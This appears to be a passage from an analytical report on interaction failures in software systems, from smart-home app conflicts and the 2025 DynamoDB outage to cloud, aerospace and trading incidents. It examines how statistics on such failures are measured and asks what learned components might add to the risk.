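Telephone companies control their own exchanges, but people who automate their homes often install small programs from developers who have never heard of one another. Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues studied 198 official and 69 third-party apps for Samsung's SmartThings system in *Understanding and Automatically Detecting Conflicting Interactions between Smart Home IoT Applications* (2020). One app unlocks the door when a sensor detects smoke, and another locks it when someone leaves home carrying a presence tag. If one person escapes a fire with the tag, the second app locks the door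 behind them.

The usual remedy for programs that share something is to make them take turns, but here that could make matters worse. The locking app might keep its turn until the owner came home, and the fire app would have to wait. The apps are written to put the door in different states, and taking turns doesn't determine which state it should be in.

The researchers examined the apps in pairs and counted a conflict when an interaction could defeat what either app was for:

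| How the two apps can affect each other | Pairs with a conflict |
|---|---|
| They use the same device | Close to 60% |
| One acts on something physical that the other senses | More than 90% |
| They share a global variable, such as "home" or "away" | About 11% |

The 90 per cent figure is high largely because the study's formal definition of a physical conflict is nearly the same as its definition of a physical interaction. A conflict requires only that one app affects something, such as motion, and the other reads a sensor that can detect it. A robot vacuum cleaner that moves past a motion sensor qualifies, even if this causes no problem. The figure for shared devices is more informative, because there the two apps have to set the same device to different values.

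The three percentages are shares of the pairs that can interact, not of all pairs. They also aren't weighted by how many homes run both apps or how often events occur in the harmful order, so they can't be used as accident rates. Trimananda and colleagues also looked at larger groups of apps and found no new pattern that needed three or more apps.

### The order in which programs act

Two deterministic programs running side by side can race, as two tasks inside the Therac-25 did, because neither program's rules determine which goes first. If each takes ten steps, there are 184,756 ways to interleave them, and the actual order depends on things like network delays and how busy each machine is. Large computing services, which run on many machines, have the same problem.

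Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, describes one such race in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon constantly adds and removes machines, so it automated the directory updates. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that each entry should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate zones so that the loss of one doesn't stop the updates.

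On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors in Northern Virginia, here called A and B, went through the following steps:

1. A picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the last one applied, and began working through the directory entries. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. A ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several entries. Meanwhile the Planner kept producing newer plans.
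3. B picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every entry.
4. B then started a clean-up routine that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and wrote its old plan over B's new one. A's check had been correct when A made it, but it was now out of date.
6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan, because it was many generations old. That plan was now the one in use, so every address disappeared from the entry.
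7. With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply a later one. Engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in that region got no answer. Engineers had found the source of the trouble by 12:38 am and restored the directory by 2:25 am. According to Gupta's lecture slides, *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (2025), the outage affected companies including Netflix, Starbucks and United Airlines, and some "smart beds" stopped working.

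Gupta, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, compares the Enactors to two students who share a lab notebook. One writes in occasional bursts, the other keeps deleting the first student's older entries, and the teacher opens the notebook to a blank page. In Gupta's version, the fast Enactor deletes the old plan before the slow one writes it. Amazon gives the reverse order, but the entry ends up blank either way. Gupta blames the engineers for assuming that a program would run fast enough, when unpredictable timing is the most basic lesson in courses on such systems.

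That criticism is fair, and it makes the outage a slightly awkward example of an unforeseen interaction, because anyone with the right training could have foreseen a race of this general type. Still, nobody at Amazon seems to have foreseen this particular race, which the company's summary calls an "unlikely interaction" between two Enactors.

It is also hard to say which part was faulty. Amazon calls the race a "latent defect" in the system that manages the directory, which is accurate for that system as a whole. But each Enactor followed its instructions. Checking first and writing later is safe as long as nothing changes in between. That would have been true with only one Enactor, but Amazon ran three to make the service more reliable.

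### Failures that outlast their cause

Fixing the directory did not end the outage. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, uses a manager program to track the physical servers that run them. The manager holds a "lease" on each server, renews it every few minutes, and won't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since shortly before midnight.

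When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the manager began re-establishing the leases. There were so many that its attempts timed out before it could complete them. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, which slowed the queue and caused more timeouts. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse" and says that its engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am they reduced the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. The leases were back by 5:28 am, three hours after DynamoDB recovered. A backlog of network updates then caused further problems until the afternoon.

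This fits the definition of a metastable failure. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) developed it further. A trigger temporarily overloads a system, and the overload sets off a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

One of their examples is a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operators put a cache in front of it, which stores recent answers and handles 90 per cent of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database, ten times what it can handle, and requests time out. The cache refills only from successful answers, so it stays empty even if the original fault lasted only a few seconds.

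Retries can keep a server overloaded after the original fault has ended. Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second and each sender tries up to three times. A brief fault makes the queue so long that every answer arrives after the sender has given up and tried again. If the normal load is 200 requests a second, the server now receives 600, so it can't catch up and the senders keep retrying. If the normal load is 90, the server receives 270, works through the queue, and recovers by itself.

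Huang and colleagues put this as a general rule. Let C be a system's normal capacity, and suppose the feedback can multiply the load by at most w and divide the capacity by at most v. The system will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

C / (w × v).

Without a cap on retries, no load is safe. With three tries per request and no loss of capacity, the safe load is a third of the capacity C. Running every system that far below capacity would be safe but very expensive, so operators knowingly run closer to the limit.

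Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common such failures are. They found 21 metastable failures and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration change or an undetected bug, and load spikes appeared in about 35 per cent of the incidents. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted three days. In over half of the cases, engineers had to turn work away to recover.

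The researchers found only 22 metastable failures in hundreds of reports, and they marked some as only plausible because the reports lacked details. But these failures accounted for at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. They seem to be rare overall but fairly common among the worst incidents. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the study doesn't show how many smaller failures of this kind occur.

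A more recent Amazon outage shows why tests miss these loops. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes how a routine upgrade in July 2024 restarted some servers and moved their data to others. A bug put many small, little-used blocks of data on a few servers, which then had to send very long status reports that arrived late. Because the reports were late, the management software treated the servers as unhealthy, removed them, and moved their data to other servers, which then began sending long reports too. Simulating a server crash during testing would have exposed the loop only if the test had put a large amount of little-used data on one server.

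Qian and colleagues' tool looks for one causal link at a time. It may find in one test that losing a server leads to lopsided data, and in another that lopsided data leads to losing a server. It then joins the two links into a loop if the conditions in the two tests appear compatible. In five widely used open-source systems, the tool found 15 loops that nobody had reported, and the developers have confirmed five of them so far.

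### Most recorded failures need few conditions

The best evidence that conventional software is not hopelessly unpredictable comes from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, who asked how many conditions must hold at once for a given failure to appear. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the answer is two.

They had three main sets of records. One covered 15 years of recalls of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration, where 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices gave enough detail to count the conditions. Another consisted of bug reports for early releases of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The third was 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, which was still in development. In their 2010 manual, Kuhn and colleagues print the results along with later figures for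 network security software. Each number in the table is the percentage of failures that needed at most that many conditions:

| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

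In every column, most failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a medical device that failed when its altitude adjustment was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. The manual also reports that a single condition was enough to trigger 93 per cent of 3,045 security flaws that let an attacker take a service offline.

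Testers don't need to try every combination of all the settings if they can cover every combination of a few at a time. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, but each test sets all ten switches and so tries 120 groups of three at once. Thirteen well-chosen tests cover every possible setting of every three switches. For a device with 20 inputs and 10 values each, one tool covers all pairs in 180 tests. Covering all groups of four might take 20,000 tests, still far fewer than the 10²⁰ needed to try every combination. The number of tests grows slowly as inputs are added, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of inputs. Increasing the group size by one multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of values per input.

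*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but adds "within reason!" It also warns that the testing isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

The 2010 manual suggests that so few conditions are enough because programmers don't write many complicated decisions. Of 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74 per cent depended on one variable and 94 per cent on at most two. If this explanation is right, it applies to code that people write by hand. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of a neural network, whose output may depend on thousands of inputs at once.

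The figures also leave out 233 of the 342 medical recalls, because nobody could count their conditions. Failures that are hard to reproduce are probably also hard to describe, so the missing cases may well be more complicated than the others. On the other hand, Kuhn and colleagues counted doubtful conditions in the browser and server reports as necessary, which will have inflated some of the totals.

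A failure with a low count can also be an interaction accident rather than a simple fault in one part. Kuhn and colleagues list Ariane 5 among the failures that needed only one or two conditions, because a high enough horizontal velocity was sufficient to trigger it, yet its parts had met their specifications. So the table is good evidence about how hard failures are to find by testing, but it doesn't show what share of them were interaction accidents.

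Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. Someone could have tried every combination of the Enactors' settings without seeing the Amazon race, because the settings were ordinary. The race occurred only if one Enactor stalled between its check and its write while the other finished its work and began cleaning up. Testing every order of events is difficult because even ten events can occur in 3,628,800 different orders.

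The 2010 manual has a separate method for testing sequences, which runs every small group of events in every order. This should catch a fault that appears whenever one event comes before another. It is much less likely to catch a fault that appears only after a long build-up, such as the Therac-25 counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, or a queue that grows until the answers come too late.

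## How often does conventional software fail through interactions?

Researchers who have searched the failure records of conventional software for something like interactions report finding it in about 16 to 44 per cent of cases. The baseline, however, is a rate, such as accidents per launch or per hour, not a share. Shares are much easier to find because calculating a rate requires counting the uses in which nothing went wrong, and few people do that.

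### A high share can go with a low rate

One formula connects the two quantities:

interaction failures per use = all failures per use × share of failures that are interactions.

Both numbers on the right have to come from the same system. Two invented programs show what can go wrong when people compare only the shares:

| | Failures per million uses | Interaction failures per million uses | Share |
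|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Program B | 20 | 8 | 40% |

A failure of program B is four times as likely to be an interaction, but program B has fewer interaction failures.

Real systems can end up like program B because engineers prevent some kinds of failure better than others. As Qian and colleagues note, engineers design distributed systems, which spread work over many machines, to tolerate individual component failures. Suppose a service has 90 component failures and 10 interaction failures a year, and its owner adds spare machines that absorb 80 of the component failures. Interaction failures now make up half the total instead of a tenth, although there are still ten a year. A high share of interaction failures may just mean that engineers have prevented most other failures.

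### Eleven of 55 cloud outages

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) gives the count that comes closest to the definition of an interaction accident. It covers cross-system interaction failures in data centres, which come from a mismatch between independent systems when neither is faulty by its own specification. The Ariane 5 failure met essentially the same criterion.

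One of their cases began with a monitoring program at Google. The monitor no longer had a valid registration, and it reported that Google's User-ID system was using zero resources. A separate quota system, which sets how much capacity each service gets, used the zero as the expected load and cut User-ID's quota. User-ID went down, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. Zero is a reasonable output for a monitor with nothing to measure, and a quota system is supposed to take capacity away from idle services. But here the quota system treated a missing measurement as evidence that User-ID was idle.

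The researchers examined 20 recent incidents each from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and all 15 incidents for which Amazon had published a summary. They judged 11 of the 55, or 20 per cent, to be cross-system interaction failures. These 11 lasted from ten minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes. Eight also damaged other services.

The 20 per cent figure is uncertain. Public incident reports often leave out technical details, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and only four of the 11 reports mentioned a code fix related to the interaction. The sample is also small. If the 55 incidents were drawn at random from a much larger set, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 32 per cent.

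The definition is also narrower than the one for interaction accidents in general. Tang and colleagues exclude cases where systems compete for the same hardware, and dependency failures, in which one system goes down and another can't work without it. They also exclude failures inside a single system, so the race that took down Amazon's DynamoDB in October 2025 would probably not qualify, because it was between two copies of the same program. Some of the self-sustaining overloads that Huang and colleagues studied may not qualify either. With a broader definition, the share of these 55 incidents would probably be higher than 20 per cent.

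### Thirty-seven per cent of what?

Tang and colleagues also write that cross-system interaction failures are common in open-source systems, at 37 per cent. They don't say what this is a percentage of, but it matches 39 out of 105, a pair of numbers in their paper.

The 105 bug reports come from the Cloud Bug Study, an older collection covering 2011 to 2014, whose creators had already labelled them as potential cross-system problems. Tang and colleagues read them and found that 39 were cross-system interaction failures, 15 were dependency failures, and the other 51 weren't cross-system problems at all. So the 37 per cent is apparently a share of reports already suspected of being cross-system problems.

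Their own, newer sample has the same limitation. It covers seven programs that companies often run together, including Spark, which processes large amounts of data, and HDFS, which stores files. The researchers looked for bug reports that named at least two of the seven in the title or summary, and kept only serious problems that developers had resolved and that had come up in real use rather than in testing. They read a random 360 of the remaining 1,428 reports and found 120 cross-system interaction failures, or 33 per cent.

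In a typical interaction failure, HDFS reported the size of a compressed file as −1. Spark checked that every file's size was zero or more, so the whole job failed.

If a third of the 1,428 reports were genuine, there were about 476 cross-system interaction failures. Their share of all failures would be 476 divided by the number of serious bug reports for the seven programs, including reports that named only one program. If there were 20,000 serious bug reports in total (an invented figure), the share would be 2.4 per cent. That would be somewhat too low, because the search missed any interaction failure whose title and summary named only one program, but it shows how far the 37 per cent could be from the share of all failures. The 20 per cent for cloud outages doesn't have this problem, because nobody picked those incidents for looking like interactions.

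### Google's internal records

Companies also keep records that they don't publish in full. After an outage, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a report on what happened and why, using a standard template. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives the five most common categories of root cause in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

| Root cause | Share of outages |
|---|---|
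| Software | 41.35% |
| Failures in the development process | 20.23% |
| Complex system behaviors | 16.90% |
| Planning of deployments | 6.74% |
| Network problems | 2.75% |

"Complex system behaviors" sounds a lot like Perrow's interactive complexity. Google's sample is far larger than Tang's and presumably includes many outages that the company never reported publicly. But Google doesn't define the category, so the two decimal places don't mean much.

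The other rows probably include some interaction failures. Google gives "faulty software interface design" as an example of a root cause, and a badly designed interface between two programs can easily produce the kind of mismatch that Tang and colleagues counted. An engineer could reasonably have filed the User-ID outage under complex system behaviors, or under software, because somebody had to change a program to fix it. The 16.90 per cent could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high if engineers used the category for outages they couldn't explain.

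Google also reports that new versions of programs triggered 37 per cent of the outages and configuration changes another 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds began with a change Google made. Hardware triggered only 2 per cent.

If most outages follow changes, failures per change may be a better measure than failures per hour. Suppose one team updates its conventional program once a month and another updates its learned component every week. The second team may have more outages per hour just because it makes more changes. A fair comparison would have to hold the number of changes constant, or at least report it.

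### Aerospace accidents

The aerospace industry has a longer record and investigates its accidents more thoroughly. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams had spent two years collecting every credibly documented case they could find. Of the 55 incidents, 31 involved spacecraft, eight involved launch vehicles and eight involved aircraft. The rest involved missiles, commercial systems and medical devices, including the Therac-25.

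Prokop has no category for interactions. The nearest is "unknown-unknowns", meaning incidents that nobody could have foreseen with reasonable effort. There were nine of these, or 16 per cent. It is tempting to use this as the share of interaction accidents, since those also involve a lack of foresight, but it leaves out some of the clearest examples. One is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft lost in 1999 because NASA used metric units and the company that built the craft used US ones. Tang and colleagues call it a classic cross-system interaction failure. Prokop classified it and two of the accidents discussed earlier as follows:

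| Accident | Where the error was | Would more code have prevented it? | Unknown-unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | Sensor input | Yes | No |
| Ariane 5 | Code | No | No |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Data | No | No |

None of the three is an unknown-unknown, and each has its error in a different place. Sorting them this way is reasonable for Prokop's purpose, which was to help engineers decide what to test and what backups to build, but it means no combination of her categories gives the share of failures caused by interactions. Some of her unknown-unknowns also arose from aerodynamics that engineers had modelled wrongly, rather than from another part of the system.

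Prokop writes that one could argue that "in all of these cases the software performed exactly as programmed". On that reading, none of the 55 incidents would involve a failed program, but a program with a bug also performs exactly as programmed. As with the Therac-25, whether the software failed depends on the standard an analyst uses to judge it.

The categories also involve a lot of judgement. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, an earlier version with 47 incidents, Prokop (2023) classed 30 per cent of them, or about 14, as involving missing code. In the later paper the share is 40 per cent, or about 22 incidents. If the later list simply added eight incidents to the earlier one, then either all eight involved missing code or Prokop reclassified some of the earlier ones.

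### Mistakes at the interface

Interface errors on the Voyager and Galileo space probes are another common piece of evidence. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Engineers found these errors while testing the spacecraft, and each could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

Lutz sorted the errors into four types. In behavioural faults, the software did something other than its requirements called for. In operating faults, it left out a necessary step, often a check on whether its input made sense. Conditional faults involved a wrong limit or threshold, and interface faults were incorrect interactions with other parts of the system. Behavioural faults made up 52 per cent of the errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo, so interface faults made up at most 48 per cent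 on Voyager and 53 per cent on Galileo, and less if there were any operating or conditional faults.

A Packt textbook cites Lutz for a figure of 44 per cent, but this combines misunderstood interfaces with missing requirements for robustness, such as handling an input that is out of range or never arrives. Only some of those robustness cases would be interactions, so the 44 per cent is not the share of interface errors.

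Lutz's more useful finding is that interface faults overwhelmingly involved poor communication between the software developers and other teams, often the systems engineers, rather than within a team. In a later NASA review, participants similarly traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of "a function or interface", not to coding errors (NASA, 2013). This category again combines interfaces with functions, and "most" could mean anything over half.

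The errors that Lutz studied did no harm because engineers caught them in testing. They show what kinds of mistakes people make when they build a spacecraft, but the mix of mistakes that survive testing could differ considerably. If testers are better at finding wrong thresholds than interface problems, interface problems will make up a larger share of what goes wrong in flight than of the errors Lutz studied.

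### Why the percentages can't be averaged

Here are the figures together:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Closest thing to an interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 55 published cloud outages | Mismatch between independent systems | 20% |
| Tang and colleagues | 105 older bug reports, labelled as possibly cross-system | The same | 37% |
| Tang and colleagues | 360 newer bug reports that name two or more systems | The same | 33% |
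| Google | Thousands of internal postmortems | "Complex system behaviors" | 16.90% |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | "Unknown-unknowns" | 16% |
| Lutz, as cited by Packt | 209 errors found in testing | Misunderstood interfaces plus missing robustness requirements | 44% |

The six percentages average about 28 per cent, but that figure isn't a share of any single population, because the rows count outages, bug reports, lost spacecraft and mistakes caught in the test laboratory. Weighting by sample size would not help, because Google's row would dominate the others and its category is undefined.

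The larger problem is that the last column measures something different in almost every row. Tang and colleagues classify the Mars Climate Orbiter as an interaction failure, but Prokop does not classify it as an unknown-unknown. If each group classified the other's cases, both shares would probably change. Only the first three rows share a definition, and two of those cover only reports that had already been selected because they looked like interactions.

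The table does support the weaker conclusion that interaction failures are an ordinary part of how conventional software fails. In the one sample where researchers applied a strict definition to outages not preselected as interactions, they still found 11 cases. Finding that, say, a fifth of a learned system's failures are interactions would therefore not be enough to show that the system is unusual.

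### Six overdoses and one rocket

The Therac-25 gave six overdoses across eleven machines, but this rate per machine doesn't account for how long the machines ran or how many patients they treated.

About 20 months passed between the first massive overdose and the last. If all eleven machines were in use throughout, they ran for about 18 machine-years, or one overdose for every three machine-years. If each machine gave 30 treatments a day on 250 days a year (invented figures), there was one overdose for every 23,000 treatments. The same accident rate sounds much worse when given per machine-year than when given per treatment.

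Both rates are also too high, because the period starts with one accident and ends with another. Including the months before June 1985, when some of the machines were already treating patients without any known overdoses, would lower them. The numerator is uncertain too, because Leveson and Turner could establish what the software did in only three of the six overdoses. Counting just those three would halve both rates.

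Ariane 5 flew 117 times between 1996 and 2023. Only the first flight was lost to an interaction accident, a rate of 0.85 per cent. With a single such loss, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 4.7 per cent.

One more case would double the rate, and an Ariane 5 launch in January 2018 might qualify. The rocket flew about 20 degrees off course because the launch team had aligned its guidance units for the usual heading, but this mission needed a different one. The satellites still reached orbit. An analyst could classify the error as an interaction between a standard procedure and an unusual mission, or as a wrong number that somebody should have caught.

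A better reason to distrust the 0.85 per cent is that engineers corrected the fault after the first flight, so the other 116 rockets flew with a different design. The original design failed on its only flight, a rate of 100 per cent. Both rates are correct, but the lower one includes the flights made after the correction, while the higher one covers only the new software's first flight.

This makes it easy to compare a learned component unfairly with conventional software. A conventional program that has run for twenty years has had most of its worst interactions fixed, often after accidents. If a new neural network replaces it and does worse in its first year, some of the difference may be due to the network being new, since a new conventional program might also have done worse than the old one.

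### Very fast crashes in the stock market

Stock markets record every trade, so researchers can search the records for trouble without waiting for reports. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent for the day.

The two US agencies that regulate these markets traced much of the crash to a feedback loop. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a pace equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, then passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume,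 so the selling program sold faster. The fall stopped after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

The mechanism resembles the one that priced a book about flies at $23.7 million, because the selling program followed a simple rule that made sense as long as high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. The regulators' account is incomplete, since US prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel.

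Smaller events of this sort are far more common. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than a second and a half (*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, 2013). To qualify as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row and lose more than 0.8 per cent. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. Nearly all went unnoticed outside the markets.

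That is probably the largest existing count of anything resembling interaction failures, and it includes a measure of exposure. But we can't tell from the prices which programs were trading or why. Golub, Keane and Poon, who examined such crashes in four especially volatile months, attribute them mainly to a type of order that can trade on one exchange without waiting for better prices on the others. A single large order of this type could use up all the nearby offers and move the price by itself, without any unforeseen interaction between programs.

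Some of the trading programs may also have used statistical models trained on data. So the figure of 14 a day can't serve as a baseline for conventional software, even if every one of those events resulted from an interaction.

### Deaths that involved computers

In *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie tried to count every accidental death worldwide in which a computer played a part, up to the end of 1992. He estimated that there were about 1,100, give or take 1,000. He attributed over 90 per cent of the deaths to problems in the interaction between people and computers, about 4 per cent to physical faults and about 3 per cent to software errors.

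MacKenzie's 90 per cent covers deaths from anything that went wrong between a person and a computer, including ordinary mistakes that a designer could have anticipated. It would also include interaction accidents in Perrow's sense, such as the case of the soldier whose GPS unit reset to his own position when he changed the battery. We can't tell from the percentage how many of the deaths were interaction accidents.

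Counting deaths also gives a few events a lot of weight. Three per cent of 1,100 is 33 deaths, and 28 of those came from one event. In 1991, a rounding error that grew over time caused a Patriot missile to miss its target, and the incoming missile killed 28 American soldiers. Similarly, seven of the 55 incidents in Prokop's list killed people. The deaths in her table add up to 403, of which 346 occurred in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Interactions could account for most of the deaths in the list or only a small part, depending on how an analyst classifies that aircraft.

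MacKenzie's total has no denominator, and it is hard to think of a good one. Computers in 1992 ran telephone exchanges, aircraft, payrolls and video games. Total hours of computer use would include billions in which nobody could have been hurt, and counting only the hours of dangerous use would require a list of dangerous uses. For one well-defined job, such as radiotherapy, somebody could in principle count the treatments.

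### What gets into the records

Accidents become famous partly because they are spectacular or strange. Engineers still discuss the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 because both have detailed reports and a surprising cause. A program that crashes because of a loose cable won't end up in a textbook. A list of well-known software accidents will therefore overrepresent accidents caused by interactions.

Cloud companies introduce a similar bias because, as Tang and colleagues note, they typically report only their most severe incidents. An invented company shows how much difference this can make. It has 1,000 outages a year, of which 50 are interaction failures, and it publishes a report whenever an outage lasts longer than an hour. Suppose 40 per cent of the interaction failures last that long, but only 10 per cent of the others do:

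| | All outages | Published outages |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction failures | 50 | 20 |
| Other failures | 950 | 95 |
| Share that are interactions | 5% | 17% |

The published share of interaction failures is more than three times the true share. If interaction failures were milder than other failures, the published share would be too low instead.

There is some reason to think interaction failures aren't milder than other failures. Tang and colleagues found no backup or recovery mechanisms specifically for interactions between systems, although each of the open-source systems had plenty for its own failures. Of their 120 open-source cases, 89 involved a crash. This suggests that 20 per cent overstates interaction failures' share of all cloud outages, including minor ones, at least for the narrow kind of interaction they counted.

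Many interactions do no harm and leave no record. The University of Chicago's Therac-20 blew fuses for the same reason that the Therac-25 killed people, and nobody would have known if Frank Borger had not investigated. Tang and colleagues tested how Spark exchanged data with Hive, a system for storing tables of data, and found 15 mismatches they had not known about. The developers have acknowledged nine of them. Both programs were mature and widely used, but only 6 per cent of Spark's integration tests covered its interaction with other systems.

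Investigators can also miss an interaction when the harm is obvious. After the first Therac-25 accidents, AECL suspected a switch and a hospital suspected a heating pad. Leveson found that several reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software without examining how it was developed. An investigator who stops at "the software failed" or "the operator made a mistake" will misclassify an interaction accident. Such errors lower the recorded share of interaction accidents, while attention to spectacular cases raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

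Some records of software failures are not public. In a training presentation, NASA (2022) describes a study of 42 software failures but gives results for only the 24 it labels "open source". If the other 18 differ systematically, for example because they involve newer or more secret systems, the published results will be misleading.

Lists of failures also leave out the failures that software prevented. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues analysed 412 failures of "operators", programs that manage cloud applications in place of human staff. They point out that these programs largely prevent human mistakes. The 412 failures alone can't show whether companies would have had fewer outages if people had kept doing the work.

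Selective reporting distorts the ratio of two failure rates less than it distorts a share or a single rate, provided that it affects both kinds of software equally. Suppose a conventional program has 50 interaction failures in a million uses and a learned component has 100, and 40 per cent of each are publicly reported. The reports then contain 20 and 40 failures, and the ratio is still two. But if people are twice as likely to report a failure when a neural network is involved, the reports will contain 20 and 80. The learned component will then appear to fail four times as often as the program it replaced, when it actually fails twice as often.

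## What could a learned component add that ordinary software lacks?

Learned components could cause more interaction accidents than conventional software because they have no complete specification, changing one part can alter how the others work, and their mistakes often look like correct answers. Conventional software has all of these problems to some degree, so only the difference in degree counts as added risk. Learned components may also prevent some interaction accidents, so they could increase or reduce the total.

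### No document to settle who is at fault

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares an income tax program with a system that captions photographs. Both work in three stages. The tax program calculates income, then deductions, then prints the tax return. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each stage against the tax rules and find the one that gave a wrong output for its input.

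The captioning system in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) has three learned stages. A detector lists words for things that may be in the picture and gives each a confidence score. A language model turns the words into 500 likely sentences without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the sentences with the picture and picks the best match.

For one photograph with no blender in it, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender with a low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three could have prevented the caption, and no document states which of them should have.

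Conventional programmers often lack such a document too. Kästner and colleagues admit that practising engineers almost never have the strong formal specifications found in textbooks. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) notes that formal models for finding feature interactions take a lot of work to build and don't exist for most real systems. Kästner and colleagues say the difference is that conventional programmers can in principle write a specification when they need one.

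One example involves two add-ons for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" in a blog post, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Once someone notices, they can fix the problem permanently by making the weather add-on run first, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for deciding when a blurry shape is a blender.

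Not knowing which part is at fault makes accidents harder to stop, though it doesn't cause them by itself. After the Ariane 5 accident, engineers knew what to correct. The designers of the captioning system had assumed that improving the detector would help most, but Nushi and colleagues found that improving the reranker would have helped more.

### Changing one input changes the others

Entanglement means that changing one input or part of a learned system changes the effect of the others. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) quotes the best-known statement of it, from a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google: "changing anything changes everything".

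A formula with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it predicts a flat's monthly rent from its number of rooms and its floor area. Every flat in the training data has one room per 25 square metres and rents for $400 per room. Training might produce weights of $250 per room and $6 per square metre, which give the right rent for every flat in the data. For example, a 50-square-metre flat has two rooms, so the formula returns $500 + $300 = $800.

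Now suppose the database stops recording rooms and sends zero instead. The formula returns $300 for the same flat. If the developers drop the room count and retrain, the weight on floor area rises from $6 to $16, even though nobody changed anything about floor area. Any other program that relied on the old weight is now wrong. If a programmer had written the two amounts as separate rules, deleting the rule about rooms would have left the rule about area at $6.

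Something similar happens with prompts, the written instructions developers give to large language models. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts with one to 19 requirements for the same task. As they added requirements, the models followed each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19 per cent. So a developer who tries to solve the specification problem by writing everything down may cause the model to follow instructions that already worked less reliably.

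The parts of a conventional program become entangled when they share something, such as the variables in the Therac-25 or the phone calls in Griffeth's study. A programmer can search the code for every place that uses a shared variable, but a learned component's weights contain no comparable list of where something shared is used.

Learned components also tend to change often, at least at large companies. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,000 of Google's automated systems for training models. Each retrained its models seven times a day on average, and about one retraining in four put a new model into use, or nearly two new versions a day. Some teams release conventional software just as often, but each release usually leaves most of the old code unchanged, whereas retraining can change every weight.

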